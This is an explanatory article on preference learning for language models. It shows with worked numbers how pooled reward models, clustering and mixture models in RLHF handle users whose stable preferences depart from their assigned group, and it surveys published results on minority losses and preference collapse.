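# How AI systems should treat people who disagree with the preference group they are placed in

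## What it means to disagree with one's own group

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people want from their choices, such as which of two answers a chatbot user picks or which films a subscriber finishes. Most people leave too few choices for a system to learn each person's preferences separately, so designers often group users into preference clusters, sets of users whom the system treats as alike because their recorded choices or stated traits are similar. Each cluster has a centre, a single point (usually an average) that represents all its members, and the system gives every member the output that suits that centre, called a group-typical answer. This works well for most members on most matters, but badly for a member who reliably wants something far from the centre on some matter. What a system should do for that person is both a statistical and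 an ethical question.

### Learning from comparisons

People recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one in advance, so developers of language models mostly collect comparisons: an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. The standard way to turn these picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

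$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

A reward model is a neural network that outputs such scores. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until the choices that annotators actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all recorded pairs, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the goal of this last step as

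$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the same model before this step. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ in the responses they tend to produce, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

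The size of $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference model, strongly affects how much training amplifies a difference in reward. In the ideal case, training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales. Suppose the reference model writes gentle and blunt feedback equally often, and gentle feedback scores one point higher. The trained model is then gentle 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small gap in reward can move a large amount of probability, so an error in combining people's judgments that looks minor in the reward model can become large in the finished system.

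The formula has no term for who is choosing. Standard training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise in measuring one shared scale, so a single reward model averages over people, and the average favours the majority. The obvious fix is to learn a separate score function for each person, but it is difficult to collect enough data from each person to do so.

### Why systems sort people into groups

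*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) observes that preference datasets typically drop the annotator's identity, which leaves about one bit of information per person. Datasets that keep it still have little data on each person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. The release it uses has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or fewer than three each on average. After filtering for users with enough material to personalise, the median user had 7 preference pairs in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM, a dataset of value-laden conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries.

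Personalizing a reward model from only a few comparisons can make its predictions worse. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a reward model with a part common to all users and a personal correction for each. When they fitted the correction for a new user from five comparisons, it fitted noise and made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than with no correction.

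Building one reward model per cluster of users is a compromise between building one per user, which *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) describes as impractical, and building one for everybody, which it describes as not optimal. If a cluster has twenty similar users with ten comparisons each, its model has two hundred comparisons to learn from. A common clustering method is K-means, which starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns each user to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its users and repeats until the assignments stop changing. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses K-means centres as starting "user prototypes", partly to handle new users who have given little feedback. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes serving new users from a model pooled over all earlier users until they make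 a first choice, then putting them in the group whose model best predicts their choices so far.

In every version, the system fills the gaps in a person's record with other people's choices. This works only to the extent that those choices predict what the person would choose.

### The dissenting member

A cluster of 100 users might be alike in most ways, including the questions they ask and the length and detail they want in answers, but differ on how blunt feedback on their work should be. On a scale from 0 (gentle) to 10 (blunt), 80 of them want 0 and 20 want 10. The cluster's centre is the average, 2, which nobody asked for, though it is close to what the 80 want.

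Each of the 20 is a dissenting member, meaning a person who is correctly placed in a cluster on most matters but has a stable contrary preference on some matter. The placement must be correct because otherwise the person would not be disagreeing with their own group, and the preference must be stable because otherwise a system would have nothing to respect. Three other kinds of user can give the same contrary answer about bluntness, and each calls for a different response.

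| User | Answers on other matters | Same question asked again | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting member | Fit the cluster | Same contrary answer | Keep the placement, serve the exception |
| Member of a small separate cluster | Depart from the cluster, in the same way as a few other users' answers | Same contrary answer | A new cluster |
| User in the wrong cluster | Fit another existing cluster | Same contrary answer | Moving the user |
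| Noisy user | Fit the cluster, roughly | Answer varies | More data, or averaging |

The system could split the 20 who want bluntness into their own cluster on this one matter, but they will not be the same people as the 15 who dislike humour or the 10 who want sources in every answer. Ten two-way matters give 1,024 possible combinations of preferences, far more than there are users in the example, so splitting by combination would bring back the shortage of data that clustering was supposed to relieve. A new cluster makes sense when the same people depart from the centre on many matters, but dissenting members depart one matter at a time.

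Only certain kinds of data can distinguish these users, and the most common kind is not one of them. Suppose a system asks each of the 100 users once, anonymously, to choose between gentle and blunt feedback, and 80% choose gentle. The stable split in the example would produce that figure, but so would a cluster in which everyone has the same mild leaning and picks gentle four times in five. The figure would also be 80% if 60 users wanted gentle feedback and the other 40 had no preference but picked at random because they had to answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no amount of anonymous forced-choice data can separate such cases.

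Asking each person the same question twice can separate persistent disagreement from inconsistent answers. Persistent disagreement here is the variance between people's average answers, with gentle scored as +1 and blunt as −1. Saravanan and colleagues show that half this variance equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer. In the stable split, two users picked at random disagree 32% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so the gap between the rates is 32 points. Where everyone shares the mild leaning, both rates are 32% and the gap is zero. In the coin-tossing cluster, the rates are 32% and 20%. That 12-point gap reflects a real difference, but it is between people who want gentleness and people who don't care, which offering "no preference" as an answer would show directly.

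People often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses a second time after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. The estimate is rough because there were only ten participants, but a single contrary answer is clearly weak evidence that someone disagrees with their group.

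Repeating a question shows whether a person's answer is stable. To determine whether the person belongs in the cluster, a system needs answers to different questions from the same identifiable user. Ge and colleagues assume that each person's liking for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and prove that one comparison per person reveals the population's average preference but not its spread, while two per person reveal the entire distribution. But a system could learn from that distribution that a fifth of a cluster wants bluntness without knowing which users do.

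The right data will not help a model that has no category for dissenting members. Political scientists met this problem with a model that sorted American voters into three groups: people whose views follow one liberal-conservative line, people in a single separate cluster with shared views, and people answering at random. *Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale, 2025) shows that this model assigns many voters with genuine mixed views to the liberal-conservative line. It matches each voter to the nearest description, and a line passes near more voters than the single point that represents the cluster. In the paper's simulation, the model put voters with liberal views in one domain and conservative views in another into the separate cluster. It classified voters with the reverse combination as ideological moderates, although the line describes them just as badly. A system that can only classify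 a user as typical, separate or random will tend to make the same mistake and classify dissenting members as typical.

### What a centre leaves out

The loss has an exact size. Let user $i$ in cluster $k$ have preference $x_i$, let $c_k$ be the average of that cluster's $n_k$ members, and let $c$ be the average of all $N$ users. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - c)^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - c)^2}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i \in k}(x_i - c_k)^2}_{\text{within groups}}$$

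The difference between a user and the overall average equals the difference between the user and their cluster's average plus the difference between that cluster's average and the overall average. When we square this and sum over all users, the cross terms cancel because the differences from a cluster's own average sum to zero.

In the example, the 80 gentle members sit 2 points from the centre and the 20 blunt members sit 8 points from it, so the within-group variance is $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 64 = 16$. The blunt members are a fifth of the group but account for 12.8 of that, or four fifths. If a second cluster mirrors the first, with 80 users at 10 and 20 at 0, its centre is 8 and its within-group variance is also 16. Across all 200 users the average is 5 and the total variance is 25, of which 9 lies between the groups and 16 within them. A system that stores only the two centres keeps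 the 9 and loses the 16. That is nearly two thirds of the variation in what people want, and it includes the dissent within each group.

Better clustering does not necessarily reveal disagreement within a group. K-means is designed to reduce the variation within groups across all issues together, not on each issue separately. If members agree on forty-nine issues and split on the fiftieth, the best available clusters may well still put both sides in the same group.

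### How common such people are

Many members of a group can disagree with it on something even when few disagree on any one matter. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) analysed the Pew Research Center's Political Typology survey and found that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. If the ten beliefs were independent and equally likely, a dissent rate of just under 6% on each would produce that figure. At 6% each over fifty matters, about 95% of people would dissent on at least one. Beliefs are not independent, so the true numbers will differ, but the more matters a system handles, the fewer of its users will be typical on all of them.

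The Pew figure comes from a single round of questions, so some of those contrary answers must be noise. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) analysed 13 policy questions put to 1,137 Americans, 513 of whom answered them again some weeks later. A person's position on a single left-right scale accounted for 14% of the variation in answers, stable personal views that this position did not predict accounted for 42%, and instability accounted for 45%. Adding a second ideological scale raised the predictable share to 24% and left instability unchanged, so around three tenths of the variation was still stable and personal. The study needed the second round of answers to separate stable dissent from noise.

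Evidence of dissent is weaker in conversations with AI systems. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from the personal corrections in PRISM or in Community Alignment, another large dataset of choices between chatbot answers. On Community Alignment this held even for users with more than 200 comparisons. Their method could detect at least some individual preferences, since accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when they planted an artificial one in the PRISM data. These results are evidence against large, general differences in taste among those users, but weaker evidence against dissent on a single matter. A choice between two answers about tax policy may not show how blunt the reader likes feedback to be, and a narrow preference would hardly change an accuracy figure averaged over every kind of prompt. Eldagla and colleagues also do not rule out individual preferences that are weaker than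 the planted one or encoded differently.

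## One centre for the whole group

A system that keeps one centre per cluster has to choose how to compute it. In the feedback example, where 80 users want bluntness 0 and 20 want 10, the common methods give different centres, mainly because they differ in how much weight they give the 20 dissenters.

### Mean, median and pooled score

The mean is 2. It minimises the sum of squared distances to the members, and squaring gives distant members extra weight, so the 20 move the centre two points towards them. This makes the feedback worse for the majority and only slightly better for the dissenters, who still get feedback 8 points gentler than they want. The median, the middle value when the members' preferences are sorted, is 0. It minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so it matches what the 80 want and would stay at 0 even if the 20 wanted 1,000 instead of 10. The dissenters can shift it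 only once they make up half the cluster.

| Centre | Output | Distance from each of the 80 | Distance from each of the 20 | Sum of distances | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 8 | 320 | Sum of squared distances |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 10 | 200 | Sum of distances |
| Midpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 | 500 | Largest distance |

The maximin rule would pick the midpoint here, which serves everyone equally badly. A point between two camps may be tolerable when they disagree about bluntness, but it is useless for some other preferences. For example, a vegetarian gains nothing from a recipe with a fifth less meat.

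Language models rarely have a dial for bluntness, so in practice the centre is usually a pooled reward model. Suppose each of the 100 users compares a gentle and a blunt response to the same draft, and 80 pick the gentle one. Let $\Delta$ be the gentle response's score minus the blunt one's. Training minimises

$$-0.8 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The derivative of this is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.8$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.8$, which gives $\Delta = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The gap is the vote share expressed as log-odds, so a 60–40 split gives 0.41 and a 99–1 split gives 4.60. Nobody in the example has a moderate liking for gentle feedback, though 1.39 is easy to misread as one that everyone shares.

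### What the pooled score measures

With two responses, then, the pooled score ranks by vote share. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with more. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. For a pool of $m$ responses,

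$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. At the minimum of the training loss, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response must equal its average win rate in the data. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

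The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs and a score for each response that can be set independently. Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, which can make the results worse. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every annotator prefers one response to another, yet a reward model that is linear in fixed features ranks the other one higher.

Unlike simple majority rule, Borda count sometimes passes over the majority's first choice for a compromise that dissenters can accept. Suppose the pool also contains a mixed response, which praises the draft but names its worst fault, and some rambling responses. The 80 rank gentle first and mixed second. The 20 rank blunt first, mixed second and gentle last. Gentle gets 80% of the vote against every other response, so it always averages 80%. Mixed gets 20% against gentle, 80% against blunt and 100%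 against each rambling response. It therefore averages 50% and loses to gentle if the pool has no rambling responses, but averages 83% and wins if there are four.

The dissenters are better off in that case only because the pool includes four responses that nobody would choose. The 80 could also undo this benefit by voting insincerely for the rambling responses over the mixed one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Similar accidents in the makeup of the pool are likely in practice, because language models generate many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies can change the scores that standard reward learning produces.

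Many developers reduce each comparison to its majority vote before training, which removes even this slim chance of a compromise. Halpern and colleagues note that this results in the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. The rule counts a 51% majority the same as a 99% one, and Gentle wins every head-to-head comparison, whatever other responses are in the pool.

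### Why intensity disappears

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the main drawback of Borda count with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms students who rely on the information.

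Suppose 80 users each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20 users each gain 10. The total change is $-80 + 200 = 120$, an average gain of 1.2 per user. But users still vote 80 to 20 against the response that mentions the grant, and the pooled model scores it 1.39 points lower than the alternative, the same gap as in the feedback example. The gap would not change if those 20 users each gained 1,000.

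Borda count loses this information because it averages each response's percentile across people's individual rankings. Someone's favourite response is at the top whether they like it slightly or their education depends on it. If a person finds most responses middling and only a few very good or very bad, those few count for less than they would in an average of benefits.

People who care a lot about a choice waver less, so votes reflect intensity up to a point. Suppose each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own benefits as scores. The 80 then pick the grant information 27% of the time and the 20 pick it practically always, so it gets 41.5% of the vote instead of 20%, but still loses. Raising the 20's gain from 10 to 1,000 would add almost nothing, because they already choose it nearly every time.

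More data of the same kind cannot solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can recover the ranking by average benefit in every case, however many pooled comparisons it has. They also prove that the two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with a mild condition on the distribution's shape. That assumption is plausible for random noise but fails for dissenting members, whose departures are large on the responses they feel strongly about and small elsewhere.

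Counting intensity can favour the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. If the system maximises total benefit, one user who gains 100 from a response outweighs 99 who each lose 1, even if that user is a fanatic or is exaggerating. But much of this conflict exists only because everyone gets the same response. A chatbot that mentioned the grant only to students who might qualify would leave the other 80 no worse off.

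### How training turns a majority into a monopoly

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the pooled model's gap of $\ln 4$. At penalty weight $\beta$, it multiplies the reference model's odds of gentle over blunt feedback by $4^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model gives both kinds equally often, the trained model is gentle 80% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 94% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.25$. So although the reward model accurately represents the 20 dissenters as a fifth of the group, training at the smaller values of $\beta$ nearly eliminates the blunt feedback they prefer.

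Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this. They show that with no penalty, a 51–49 split is enough for the model to give the majority's response every time. The reference model can cause the same problem even at $\beta = 1$. If it already gives gentle feedback 90% of the time, the odds of gentle feedback go from 9 to 1 before training to 36 to 1 after it, or 97%. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small language models, the reference model's preference within a pair was often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's was more even. They suspect this is because the responses differ in length, and a longer text has a lower probability.

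Collapse is not inevitable. At $\beta = 2$, the model in the example would be gentle only 67% of the time, so its responses would vary more than the users' preferences do. More generally, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), whether the ideal trained model is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the reference model and the human distribution used for comparison.

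Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the trained model's probabilities match the reward model's. By their measure, a practical version brought two models 29% and 41% closer to that match than standard training did. In the feedback example, a perfect match would mean that everyone gets gentle feedback 80% of the time and blunt feedback 20% of the time. The model would give some blunt feedback, but without directing it to the dissenters, who would still get the wrong kind four times in five. Each of the 80 would now get the wrong kind one time in five. Overall, 68% of answers would suit the person receiving them, against 80% if the model were always gentle.

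To suit each user, a system must choose its response after it knows what that user wants. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares two systems. One is a model trained on a reward that gives fixed weights to several criteria, such as helpfulness and style, and the other selects responses once it knows the user's weights. If the user's weights favour a different best response and the penalty is small enough, the trained model does strictly worse by those weights than the system that selects later.

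The dissenter can most simply tell the system by asking for blunt feedback. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether such requests still work after one-sided training. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end at a time and tested them on questions left out of the training.

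With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the desired answers, the models soon picked the trained side on nearly every question when the prompt named no perspective. With more training, they also got worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to. Weaker penalties made this decline worse in reinforcement learning and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Mostly, the models had stopped recognising which answer matched the requested view. The decline came later in free-form writing, and some models could still argue for a view after they had stopped picking the answer that matched it.

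The damage was largely reversible. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models that could almost never follow both perspectives on a question and briefly trained them to recognise which answer expressed which view. The models could then follow both perspectives on more than 90% of questions, and they mostly kept their trained default. So a system can default to the majority view and still serve a dissenter who speaks up, if its developer trains it to. The main experiments used labels that all favoured one side, a harsher signal than an 80–20 split, and ran each configuration once. They show what one-sided labels can do, but not how much of this training commercial models have had.

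### How far one reward must miss a subgroup

Chakraborty and colleagues put a lower limit on the mismatch between a single reward model and any one subgroup $u$:

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

- $\phi^*$ is the list of parameters that best fits everyone's pooled choices, and $\phi_u^*$ is the list that best fits the subgroup's choices alone. The left side is the distance between them.
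- $\eta_u$ is the subgroup's share of the data, so the limit rises as the subgroup shrinks.
- $D$ is the largest size that a response's feature vector can have.
- $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the subgroup is. It is the distance between the subgroup's choice probabilities and those of some comparison group, minus the largest distance between any other group and that comparison group.

The result holds if data is unlimited, each score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and $\epsilon$ is positive. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them.

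Suppose the dissenters in the feedback cluster pick the gentle response 5% of the time and the other members pick it 95%. Then $\epsilon = 0.9$ and $\eta_u = 0.2$. If a single feature is $+1$ for gentle and $-1$ for blunt, $D = 1$ and the limit is $0.9 \times 0.8 / 4 = 0.18$. The actual mismatch is 2.08, more than ten times as large, so the limit is correct but loose.

The limit becomes looser still for dissenters inside a well-made cluster. If only one prompt in fifty involves bluntness and the members agree on everything else, the average distance between the two groups falls to 0.018 and the limit to 0.0036, while the mismatch on bluntness stays at 2.08. If the cluster contains three groups of dissenters who depart equally from the core, each on a different matter, $\epsilon$ is zero whichever comparison group one picks, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The published version therefore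 suits one distinctive minority better than scattered dissent, though an earlier line of the proof, which weights each group by its size, still gives a positive limit when the core is large.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend this result to the finished language model. They give a lower bound, which they call an impossibility result, on how much a subgroup loses by having this model instead of one trained for it alone. The bound grows as the penalty weight falls.

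Their experiments show larger losses than the bound requires. They trained single reward models on two groups with different preferences, varied the ratio between the groups, and measured how often the model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
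| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the damage happens by 2:1, where the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. The reported total is the unweighted average of the two groups, but a developer whose test data had the same 10:1 mix as the training data would calculate 0.689, slightly above the 0.686 at 1:1, and would see no sign of a problem.

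The losses carried over to the language models trained on these rewards. For three pairs of groups, the 10:1 models' answers beat the original model's 45% to 46% of the time by the minority's standards, so training left the minority slightly worse off. Each comparison used just 50 prompts, but the three results agree.

A smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues suggests that a minority's preferences can go unmet even when they don't conflict with the majority's. In the preference data, 80% favoured positive film reviews regardless of length, and 20% favoured short ones regardless of tone, so a short, positive review would have satisfied both groups. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews without regard to length. A model trained for the worst-off group, using several learned rewards, wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

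In the accuracy test, GPT-4 played the annotators, following written descriptions of each group's preferences. These simulated groups are probably more uniform than real ones, and they were designed to disagree with each other on the question being tested. The figures are therefore better evidence of how pooling affects a coherent minority than of how much a typical dissenting member loses.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

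If pooling hurts minorities, a natural response is to stop settling disagreements before training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, for 27,375 ratings in total. An average of 3.1 people rated each response, and the raters disagreed about 85% of the time.

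Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. The figures are changes in toxicity relative to the untrained models, so a larger drop is better.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
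| Only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though it keeps only one rating per response. The other methods also keep at most one, so part of the gain from keeping every rating could come from having more training examples. Two ratings of 1 and one of 5 give a majority vote of 1 and a rounded average of 2, so the average partly reflects the third rater's view.

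This is good evidence against majority voting, but only indirect evidence about dissenting members. Averaging, like voting, removes the record of who disagreed, yet it performed about as well as preserving the disagreement in full. The study also used GPT-4o-mini to judge how toxic the models' answers were, and didn't measure whether people in the minority preferred those answers.

In the same ratings, people disagreed a lot even within familiar social groups. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity separately among women, men, liberals, conservatives, and White and Black participants. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across these groups. Some of that disagreement must be noise, but even if each group had its own centre, many members would still be far from it.

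## Several groups at once: mixture models

A single set of preferences cannot serve two groups that disagree, so a system can instead learn several sets and work out which one each user holds. A mixture model does this by assuming that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own reward model and share of the users. It infers the groups from people's choices, so nobody has to label users in advance. This can greatly help a minority whose members agree with one another on most matters, but it helps a dissenting member much less, because the better the system gets at identifying that person's group, the more confidently it gives them the group's typical answer.

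### How the system finds the groups

The difficulty is circular. If a system knew each user's group, it could train a reward model on each group's comparisons. If it had the reward models, it could place each user in the group whose model best predicts that user's choices. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two tasks. The version that Chakraborty and colleagues use runs as follows:

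1. Start with one reward model per group, making sure that the models differ at least slightly.
2. For each user $i$ and group $k$, calculate the likelihood $L_{ik}$, which is the probability that group $k$'s model gives to the choices the user actually made.
3. Assign each user to the group with the highest likelihood.
4. Retrain each group's reward model on the comparisons of the users now in that group.
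5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the assignments stop changing.

The likelihood multiplies the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the comparisons in the user's record $D_i$:

$$L_{ik} = \prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in D_i} \sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big)$$

This is K-means with a different measure of closeness. A user's nearest group is the one whose reward model gives the user's choices the highest probability.

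Step 3 is a hard assignment, since each user counts fully towards one group and not at all towards the others. Soft assignment gives each user a probability of belonging to each group:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k L_{ik}}{\sum_j \rho_j L_{ij}}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is group $k$'s share of the population. Step 4 then trains every reward model on everybody's comparisons, weighted by each user's probability of belonging to that model's group, so a user with a 70% chance of belonging to group 1 and a 30% chance of belonging to group 2 influences the two models in that proportion.

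Hard assignment can make a group's reward model overfit when the group has few users. Fully soft assignment can blur the groups together. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a compromise they call leaky EM, which assigns each user to one group but gives the user a small fixed weight in all the others. They tested it on four simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users. Removing the small weights lowered the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users on every robot, including a drop from 0.481 to 0.364 on one of them.

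When groups are clearly distinct, EM can find them quickly. In one test by Chakraborty and colleagues, half of 60 simulated users wanted answers that a primary school pupil could follow, and the other half wanted answers that only a PhD student could follow. By the fourth round, every user was in the correct group.

### The right group and the wrong answer

Suppose a system has learned two groups of equal size and has a user's answers to ten two-way questions. Members of each group give its typical answer with probability 0.8. The user gives group 1's typical answer to 8 questions and group 2's to 4. (The groups share a typical answer to two of the questions, so those count for both.) The ratio of the likelihoods is

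$$\frac{L_1}{L_2} = \frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.8^4 \times 0.2^6} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^4 = 4^4 = 256$$

The user therefore belongs to group 1 with probability 256/257, or 99.6%. Hard assignment puts the user in group 1 and gives them that group's answer on the two points where they disagree with it.

Soft assignment produces almost the same output. On a point of dissent, where the user sides with group 2, it gives the user's real answer a probability of $0.996 \times 0.2 + 0.004 \times 0.8$, or 20.2%, compared with 20% under hard assignment. Soft assignment changes the prediction much only when a user's group is uncertain, and this user's group is nearly certain. More data of the same kind would shrink the difference further. If the user had answered 100 questions and matched the groups at the same rates, the ratio in favor of group 1 would be $4^{40}$, or about $10^{24}$.

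The model also cannot represent an exception. It assumes that once we know a user's group, each answer is independent of the others, so it treats a contrary answer as either a slip or a sign that the user belongs to another group. Repetition is the best evidence that someone has a stable contrary preference, but in this model it can move them into the wrong group. Suppose one of the two points of dissent is blunt feedback, and the user keeps choosing it. Each further choice divides the odds that they belong to group 1 by four. After four further choices, the odds are even. After eight, the system is 99.6% sure that the user belongs to group 2, and it starts giving them group 2's answers on the six questions where they side with group 1 against group 2.

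Grouping users separately on each matter would avoid this. If 80% of users typically want gentle feedback and 20% typically want blunt, the odds that a new user belongs with the gentle group are 4 to 1. One blunt choice makes the odds even, and a second makes them 1 to 4, so the system can start giving this user blunt feedback without changing their other placements. But only choices about feedback count, and most users have made few or none.

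*MiCRo* (2025) offers a partial solution with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models in which each group's weight depends on the prompt, so a group can matter a lot for one topic and little for another. But those weights alone cannot tell apart two users who send the same prompt, so the system still needs evidence of what each person wants on that topic.

### How many groups

A designer could also try to capture dissent by adding groups. Suppose that ten matters, including bluntness, each split the 100 users in the feedback example 80 to 20, and that dissent on one does not predict dissent on another. Each matter adds 16 to the within-group variance, so the total is 160. Splitting the cluster by bluntness removes 16 and leaves 144. Splitting it on five matters removes half the variance but takes $2^5 = 32$ groups. The largest group has about 33 members, who are typical on all five matters. The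 other 31 groups share the remaining 67 people, an average of about two each.

Using several groups works better when people differ in only a few ways. In simulations by Kim and colleagues with 50 or 100 labels per user, three or five groups gave users higher welfare than either one pooled policy or a separate model for each user. But the scripted users differed only in how they weighted three traits, such as stability and energy efficiency, so a few groups could cover most of the variation.

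The number of responses in each ranking also limits how many groups a system can find. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, which extend the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. They adapt an earlier proof that anonymous rankings of $m$ responses cannot identify $k$ groups if $m \le 2k-1$. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and three groups need at least six. A pairwise comparison ranks only two responses, which is too few even for two groups. In a synthetic test, a model trained on pairs did no better than random guessing at recovering three or four groups.

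Li and colleagues describe two populations that look identical if we only see rankings of two or three responses at a time. In one, half the people rank four responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In the other, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. A system needs this kind of information to tell a typical member of a group from a dissenting one.

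Two other works make the same point about pairwise data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that identifying user types requires additional assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses richer feedback, such as a third answer option, as a remedy.

Li and colleagues instead have a language model write extra responses and add them to the bottom of each ranking. The extra responses make the groups identifiable under certain assumptions, but they contain no new human judgments. The method also assigns each ranking to a group separately, so one person's rankings can fall into different groups. This allows for dissent during training. But when the same person sends a new prompt, there is no ranking yet to show which group's answer to use.

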